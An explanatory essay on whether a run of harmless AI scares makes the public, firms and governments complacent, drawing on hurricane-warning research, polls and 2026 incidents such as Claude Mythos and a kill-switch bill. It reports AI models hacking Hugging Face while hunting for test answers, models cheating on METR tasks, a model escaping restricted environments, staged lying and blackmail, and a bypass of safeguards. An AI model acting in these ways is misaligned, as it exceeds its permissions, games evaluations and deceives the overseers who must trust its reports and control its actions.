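Suppose people fear that the eleventh AI scare has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. If each of the first ten was just as dangerous, people had only about an 11 percent chance of getting through them all, so ten harmless scares are a strong reason to doubt the 20 percent figure. But if the danger doubled with each scare and reached 20 percent only at the eleventh, they had about an 81 percent chance of getting through the first ten. In either case, someone who began with even odds between that danger and no danger at all would have put the chance of disaster in the eleventh scare at 10 percent. After ten harmless scares, that estimate should fall to about 2 percent if the danger is steady,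 but only to about 9 percent if it doubles each time.

These numbers are invented, and the danger could also shrink if safeguards improved faster than the models did. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that capabilities are instead advancing faster than the ability to control them.

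As AI systems become more capable, complacency becomes less reasonable, but it may also become more common at first, because weak systems fail in ways that look silly. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, compares early AI threats to a small child coldly threatening to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that children almost always grow up into people with ordinary morals, but nobody has the same assurance about AI. As systems become stronger, their failures start to harm people. Further growth in capability should then make complacency less likely, since obvious signs of harm tend to cancel the reassurance of a near miss.

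### What failed predictions show about forecasters

The argument that the hazard is growing is easy to abuse. If people respond to every harmless release by saying that the next one will be different, no harmless release can ever count as evidence against their view. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel in 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings of AI safety advocates because new systems kept coming out and the world did not end. A long run of failed predictions is evidence about how reliable the forecasters are, even if the hazard is growing.

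How much credibility forecasters should lose after a run of safe AI releases depends on the risk they predicted. A forecaster who gives each of ten releases a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster expects about an 82 percent chance that all ten will be safe, so ten safe releases hardly hurt that forecaster's credibility. A forecaster who gives each release a 30 percent chance of disaster expects only about a 3 percent chance of ten safe releases, and should lose much more credibility if they occur.

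Many AI warnings are hard to score because they include no probability or date. Some are not due yet. In 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so the prediction can't fail before 2043. A call for precautions can be justified even if the harm never happens. Under the rule p > C / L, a precaution against a loss 100 times its cost is worth taking when the chance of the loss is just above 1 percent, although it will prove unnecessary nearly 99 times out of 100.

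Safety researchers had warned for years about misalignment, meaning that a model takes actions its users did not intend. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that until recently people had often dismissed this as science fiction. The hack made those researchers look more reliable about how models would behave, but it gave much less evidence about whether they are right that misalignment could end in catastrophe.

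### A short record

Hurricane forecasters can check their forecasts against hundreds of earlier ones, but researchers have kept the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, only since 2018. It had 861 entries by December 2024, half of them from 2022 or later, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The increase could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more attentive journalists. Shrishak (2023) points out in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* that lists of this kind depend on media reports. Near misses are therefore especially likely to be missing from them.

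Researchers have useful figures on minor misbehaviour. Scanlon and Egan cite the evaluator METR, which found that on its hardest tasks at least one in six successful completions by leading models involved cheating. But analysts can't use these figures the way nuclear engineers use accident precursors, because nobody has a model of how a cheating AI agent might end up causing a catastrophe.

This condition makes complacency more likely with AI. People with only a vague idea of the danger have good reason to lower their estimate of it after a few harmless events, as the newcomer to the coast did, but they have no trusted number to check it against and may not notice when they have lowered it too far. For the same reason, a single frightening incident can raise their estimate too much.

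### Seeing how close harm came

After Irma, forecasters could show how high the water would have risen at Naples if the storm had stayed on its earlier track. After the Hugging Face hack, outsiders could see what the models had taken but could not tell what the models might have done with a different goal or more time. The evidence suggests that even OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack.

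Other near misses may never become public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes in Scanlon and Egan's article that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wonders whether OpenAI came forward only because law enforcement was already investigating and, if so, how many similar events have gone unseen.

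A hidden near miss cannot produce the near-miss effect in the public, because nobody outside the company knows it happened. The public can still be too relaxed, like a town that never learned a hurricane had passed offshore. Inside the company, however, staff may see the same kind of failure many times without serious harm and come to treat it as normal, so complacency could be most likely among the people best placed to prevent the next incident.

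The incidents that do become public can mislead in the other direction. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that many alarming examples of models lying or using blackmail come from experiments in which researchers staged a conflict. Someone who mistakes a staged test for a real escape may feel tricked after learning the details and trust the next report less.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has tried to make it easier to judge how close an AI incident came to causing harm. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), it rated three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models as Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. A shared scale would let people compare incidents, as hurricane categories let them compare storms. But readers can't work out from a level whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

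### Firms and governments instead of households

A family that fears a storm surge can drive inland, but people have no equivalent way to escape a dangerous AI system. They can install security updates or stop using a chatbot, but neither would prevent another company's model from attacking a hospital. They can also write to politicians to ask for action, though one letter is unlikely to change the outcome.

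Individual reactions are harder to interpret for AI scares than for hurricanes. Someone who ignores an AI scare may feel safe, or may be just as worried as before and see nothing useful to do. In the Protective Action Decision Model, the second person has low response efficacy, and a more frightening warning would not help. But telling a pollster that one supports stricter rules takes very little effort, so many people could go on supporting them after several harmless scares, even if their worry had fallen enough to stop them evacuating for a hurricane.

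Firms and governments make the expensive decisions about AI. A family that stays for a storm risks its own lives, whereas an AI company that releases a dangerous model puts most of the risk on other people. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $1 billion and that a disaster would cost society $100 billion. Delay is then worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If the company would bear only $5 billion of the loss, it would gain from delaying only if the chance were above 20 percent. A few harmless incidents might lower its estimate from 25 to 15 percent. It would then release the model, even though the risk it estimated was still well above society's 1 percent threshold.

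Companies have mixed motives. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that in the week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. But by August, OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because of its hacking ability and slowing some research, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. A company also has its reputation and customers to protect, which may matter more to it than its share of the damage. Overall, this condition makes complacency more likely among firms, because they collect the gains from going ahead and bear only part of the loss.

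### Who gives the warning

Hurricane officials may prefer to warn too often, since people blame them more for missing a deadly storm than for an unnecessary evacuation, but they don't profit when a storm sounds powerful. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that build it, and saying a model is dangerous enough to hack another company also makes it sound like a very capable product. Kahn and Forlini write that many people have accused the companies of using danger as marketing. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to obtain rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

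Casey Newton met the same suspicion after posting about OpenAI's troubles on Bluesky. Some users said the attack was a marketing stunt. Others said there was nothing to worry about because models have no intentions of their own or merely reflect their training data. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responds in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) that OpenAI lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement became involved, which would be a strange way to advertise. The Bluesky replies came from people angry enough to answer a post, so they are a poor guide to how common these views are.

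A company's warning can still be persuasive because the company seems to be admitting a fault. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter essay, suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the laboratories themselves stressed its importance. Few people had reacted in April, when Anthropic reported deep in a 244-page technical document that its Mythos model could escape from restricted environments.

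Some people also give up their jobs to warn about AI. A September 2026 article in Fortune compares several such departures. When Hinton left Google in 2023, and when two senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, the public had little existing hostility to AI for their warnings to build on. A resignation in February 2026, when opposition to data centres was growing, was better received. If people simply tired of warnings, the earliest should have been received best. The 2026 response suggests that other grievances about AI can outweigh fatigue, although a handful of resignations is weak evidence.

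On the whole, the mix of messengers makes a cry-wolf effect more likely with AI than with hurricanes. It matters less for the near-miss effect, which does not depend on distrust.

### Orders that override private judgement

An official warning was the best predictor of evacuation in the surveys that Huang pooled. A warning can persuade people who feel safe to leave, since they don't have to work out the danger for themselves. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an order to a company to shut down a model, from an official with clear authority to give it.

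Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed something close to this in July 2026. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a separate bill that would leave companies in control of the kill switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy objected that another study could cause further delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks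 AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

The US government has already stopped a model without such a law. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after the company strengthened the safeguards. Kahn and Forlini also report that OpenAI held back the first release of a model at the government's request.

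These actions show that officials can override a company's judgement, but the officials had to improvise. Florida's emergency managers draw up evacuation zones years in advance, so they don't have to work out which streets are low-lying during a storm. There is no similar plan for AI, so more depends on what a few officials think of the latest scare and whether previous ones have reassured them. Complacency is therefore more likely to affect what happens. A shutdown law would reduce this problem but not remove it, because an official who felt safe could still decide not to use it.

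### Ignored near misses in organisations

AI safety depends heavily on organisations, so Tinsley's 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is in some ways a better guide to it than the studies of households. Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, and perhaps most, follow near misses. According to Engineers Ireland, an earlier Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen examined cases as different as the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout and the poor reception of the iPhone 4.

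Near misses can precede every disaster and still rarely lead to one. Suppose an industry has 500 near misses and two disasters, each coming shortly after a near miss. Only 2 of the 500 near misses came just before a disaster. A manager who ignored any particular near miss would usually see no harm follow, which helps to explain how ignoring them becomes a habit. Gwern thinks many accidents in complex systems happen this way, when people with an incentive to continue treat each harmless fault as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

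After a near miss in technology, engineers may be able to fix what went wrong, which residents can't do after a hurricane. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *Will there be warning shots?*, recalls that after the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew, NASA's engineers worked out exactly what had failed. Six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the Moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI, where a model can behave in ways nobody predicted. If developers can't find the underlying cause, they may patch the visible behaviour and feel safer than they should.

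### Warning shots or growing indifference

People who expect minor incidents to prompt action often call them warning shots, meaning events that do limited harm but alert others to a larger danger. Wallich called the Hugging Face hack a clear warning shot. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the hack might not bring regulation by itself, but that there had now been enough wake-up moments to make the trend clear. On this view, scares accumulate as evidence of danger instead of wearing people out. Alexander thinks the hack will also persuade people who refuse to take a risk seriously until it has happened.

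Washington's behaviour offers some support for this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Mythos had not caused a disaster, so its capabilities alone were enough to alarm them.

An older precedent is the Morris worm, a graduate student's faulty program that spread to about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. The first Computer Emergency Response Team was announced five weeks later, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). This minor accident did prompt a response, but the team began with four part-time workers, and a wider network took some 15 years to build. A response that slow may be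 adequate for a stable hazard, but it is much less useful for one that grows every few months.

Gwern expects indifference instead. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible happened that time. The same incident can look like a narrow escape to one person and an easily fixed bug to another, and each repetition makes the behaviour more familiar. These two interpretations closely match the distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses. *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025) likewise reports experts' warnings that people may not take AI risks seriously until a catastrophe happens, when it could be too late.

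The evidence in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* doesn't fit either view neatly. The paper lists several serious incidents over the previous nine months that drew little response, which looks like indifference. But the July hack then led members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general to demand answers, so people could still be alarmed despite the earlier neglect. Many had probably never heard of the earlier incidents, so those incidents couldn't have made them complacent.

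### What each side predicts

If minor incidents work as warning shots, a visible one should lead to measures that outlast the news coverage, such as mandatory incident reports, outside audits or a shutdown law. Later incidents should bring faster and stronger responses, because each adds to the evidence. Hearings and new bills would be only weak evidence of this effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had three AI bills before it in September 2026 and no timetable for voting on any of them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought a safety law was unlikely before the November election but expected lawmakers to keep AI near the top of their agenda.

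If harmless incidents make people indifferent, we would expect equally serious ones to get less attention over time, companies to return to their earlier release schedules, and politicians to let emergency measures lapse. If the near-miss effect caused this decline, people would still believe reports of what the models did but find them less frightening, whereas the cry-wolf effect would make people increasingly doubt the reports or the motives behind them.

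A stronger reaction to a more serious AI incident would not settle the dispute, just as the higher evacuation rate for Fran did not rule out a cry-wolf effect after Bertha. If AI incidents are becoming more serious, each could cause more alarm than the last even as people become harder to alarm. A fair test would have to compare incidents of similar severity, or ask the same people about the same kind of incident several times.

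## What has happened to concern and readiness to act after AI scares?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people who are told about a series of harmless AI scares support fewer precautions than people who aren't. The closest evidence comes from experiments on single warnings, the history of a few real scares, and opinion polls. Americans were about as concerned about AI in 2026 as in 2023, and their overall view of it hardly changed after that year's two biggest scares. Harmless scares may have no effect on concern, or they may have calmed people while other news alarmed them.

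### Experiments on single warnings

The largest experiments tested whether talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) showed people different accounts of AI's dangers in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. People who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about AI's current harms.

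Reading one kind of AI warning therefore doesn't seem to reduce people's concern about another. But participants read the warnings in a single sitting, so no prediction had time to fail. The results can't show whether people would still listen to a warning after many earlier ones had not come true.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey by Menon and Zhang in which three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a fourth group read no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. Now that 2026 has come, the researchers could question the same people again. If those who had read the 2026 prediction trusted new warnings less than those who had read the 2060 one, that would suggest a cry-wolf effect, provided they remembered the prediction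 and thought it had failed.

Warnings of extinction may have so little effect at first that a later decline wouldn't be visible. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction mobilised people least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. If a first warning persuades only 3 people in 100, even a strong near-miss effect can lower that figure by at most 3 percentage points.

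Reports of actual misuse have a clearer effect. In the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support stopping AI development completely, and favoured stricter oversight. Among people who had not read about the deception, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats already supported a ban. However, the experiments described AI being misused, so they are more comparable to a storm that knocked down a tree than to one that did no damage.

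The Hugging Face hack had a similar effect in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In late July, the script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about, citing warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the hack, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to the participants. Most had never heard of the hack, and many were horrified.

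This fits the idea that a near miss with obvious signs of danger alarms people. But the groups were small, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants in the first round had also supported all six proposed safety policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, people could keep supporting regulation even if they became less worried.

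An experiment on repeated scares would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one group about several AI scares that ended harmlessly, tell another how close those scares came to causing harm, and tell a third nothing. Everyone would then read about a new incident and choose whether to support a precaution with a clear downside, such as delaying a useful medical model by a year. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent. That is far fewer people in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

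### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two computer science graduates had published their own version.

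GPT-2 did not cause harm on the scale that people had feared. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model can't explain much of this, because anyone could download it from November on. There is also no well-known case in which GPT-2 nearly caused a disaster and luck prevented it. Most likely, people overestimated how dangerous this model was. OpenAI itself had been fairly tentative, describing its decision to hold the model back as an experiment.

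GPT-2 was therefore closer to a false alarm than to a near miss. People who remember it have some reason to be sceptical when a company says a model is too dangerous to release, but much less reason to think that stronger models are safe. By 2024, AI deception in election campaigns was a serious enough concern that researchers studied how voters reacted to it.

A false alarm can also affect the people who give warnings. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet suggests that people who see real risks from AI may stay silent because they fear they won't be believed the next time. The public would then hear fewer warnings, and a poll about how people respond to warnings would not detect this.

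### Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face hack in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reshape cybersecurity. The main fear was that attackers could use such a model to break into widely used software. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join.

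A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one, a website about the Mythos models. Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went only to trusted partners.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarming video about Mythos, later said there was about an even chance that its abilities had been overstated. He also set out the case against that view in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

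In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Some of the disagreement about Mythos arose because testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes Mythos Preview as a step up, in a field where AI was already improving quickly.

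The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real.

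Containment seems to explain the lack of a disaster before June better than luck does. Mythos was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, but Anthropic decided who could use it, and its partners were repairing their software. The lack of a disaster that spring was therefore poor evidence that the model would have been harmless if everyone could have used it. Epoch AI concluded that with wide access, successful attacks would probably have risen sharply unless repairs had been much faster. Luck may have mattered more after the June release, because safety then depended more on the safeguards, and Amazon found a way around those on an Anthropic model that same month.

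The Hugging Face hack in July is the clearest near miss of the three. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so its precautions are unlikely to explain why the damage was limited. Hugging Face's defences may have helped, and it may also have helped that the models were looking for test answers rather than trying to cause harm. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it distributes and no bulk copying from its databases. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove nothing was taken.

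### Polls before and after the scares

Polls allow a rough comparison of concern before and after these events. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with randomly recruited participants and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. Some pollsters have also repeated the same question. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports yearly results from the Pew Research Center, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) goes back to 2023. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) gives results from two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provide shorter comparisons.

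| Source | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| The Star | Worried about increased use of AI | 68% (2023) | 73% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
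| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

None of these series begins early enough to show how people reacted to GPT-2. In Pew's results, nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release brought AI to a mass audience. The share of concerned people has barely changed since. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that can't explain the jump after 2022.

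Gallup's results look more like fading alarm. Between 2023, when prominent scientists warned of extinction, and 2025, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 percentage points. But Pew's figure fell by only 2 points over the same period, and people may have given Gallup a more favourable answer because they found AI useful, without feeling safer from catastrophe. YouGov (2025), by contrast, found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025.

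The Annenberg survey is the best available evidence on how opinion changed after the Mythos announcement, because the same 1,241 people answered before it and two to three months afterwards. The share of them expecting AI to have a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so a large increase in general pessimism about AI is unlikely. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, but the interval for that change narrowly included zero.

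Quinnipiac's two polls cover a longer period, from before Mythos until after the Hugging Face hack. The share expecting more harm than good was 55 percent in March, by Roser's figures, and 53 percent in September. With about 1,400 people in each poll, chance could easily explain the difference. The hack may have had so little effect on opinion partly because many people didn't know about it. Most focus group participants had not heard of it before the researchers told them.

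Few polls have repeatedly asked about catastrophe itself. YouGov found that the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent that June, a difference only slightly larger than chance could explain. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two pollsters' results are not directly comparable, because YouGov asked about AI causing the end of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether it could "potentially threaten" survival. They also found respondents differently. YouGov polled people who had signed up to take polls, whereas Quinnipiac phones random numbers.

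### Why a rising trend does not rule out a near-miss effect

Concern can rise even while harmless scares are making people calmer. The change that a poll records is roughly

change in concern = effect of new dangers, harms and news coverage − reassurance from harmless scares

The share of Americans worried about AI rose by 5 points between the Reuters/Ipsos polls of 2023 and 2026, but this doesn't show whether harmless scares reduced concern. New dangers and harms might have raised the share by 5 points while the scares had no effect, or raised it by 15 points while the scares lowered it by 10. The higher evacuation rate for Fran than for Bertha in South Carolina was ambiguous for the same reason.

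People had many other reasons to worry about AI during these years, as models became more capable and companies used them in more products. In one Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, before the Mythos announcement. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, though views of AI's overall impact stayed about the same. Someone worried about jobs and electricity bills could tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good while becoming less afraid that a model will escape.

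Anger about AI has risen along with worry. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of people who felt angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The second survey came soon after the Hugging Face hack, but there was no survey just before the hack, so the increase can't be attributed to it.

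Steady concern doesn't prove that scares reassure people either. Opinion may be hard to change, as Menon and Zhang found with predictions about jobs. Individual answers in the Annenberg survey changed more than the averages suggest. The correlation between people's views of AI's impact in the two waves was 0.64, so some people may have become calmer and others more alarmed. But some of that variation is probably noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way.

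In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 percent of non-users. Months of harmless use may have reassured the heavy users, but people who were already worried may also have chosen not to use AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether harmless use reduces concern. A better test would be to remind a randomly chosen group of earlier scares before asking everyone about a new one.

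### Support for precautions and personal behaviour

Most Americans say they want precautions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Given several options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In an AP-NORC poll that same month, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These polls show plenty of support for caution after the scares, but not whether there would have been more if the scares hadn't happened.

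Many people who fear AI don't treat it as a priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters before the Hugging Face hack, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two most important issues, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The voters who thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25 percent of all voters, or about 93 percent of those who thought extinction was likely. The two-issue limit exaggerates the gap, because someone could rank AI third, behind healthcare and the cost of living.

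People's use of AI doesn't closely follow their concern about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI fell from 51 to 38 percent. But in the Annenberg survey, near-daily use fell from 22 to 16 percent between the two waves in 2026. The fall was largest among adults under 30, so school and university holidays may explain some of it. Giving up a chatbot also offers little protection, so it is a poor equivalent of evacuation.

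### What companies and governments did

Companies took several costly precautions. After restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic waited nine weeks to release a model of the same class to the public. OpenAI had taken about nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but the shorter delay in 2026 doesn't show that companies had become less careful. Anthropic added safeguards to the public model and kept Mythos 5 restricted, whereas OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2.

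After the Hugging Face hack, it was less clear whether OpenAI would follow its own rules. Its safety policy says it will halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the models in the hack met that standard, but it told Fortune it was carrying out a thorough review. The chipmaker Nvidia also launched an industry alliance on AI security after the hack. OpenAI later delayed its Astra model, so the hack did lead to some restraint, but that delay doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying future releases.

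The hack also held Congress's attention for more than two months. Lieu and Moran had introduced their shutdown bill by July 24 (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Two other House members proposed security standards for AI agents on September 3 (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) described separate demands for information later that month. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30.

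Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that the growing number of AI-related cyber incidents raised the question of whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. A legal group had sued OpenAI the day before, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

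Congress's slowness to vote on its AI bills is not good evidence of a near-miss effect. A senator who fears losing to China is worried about C, the cost of the precaution in the rule p × L > C. That senator could take the hack as seriously as Hawley does and still vote against slowing down.
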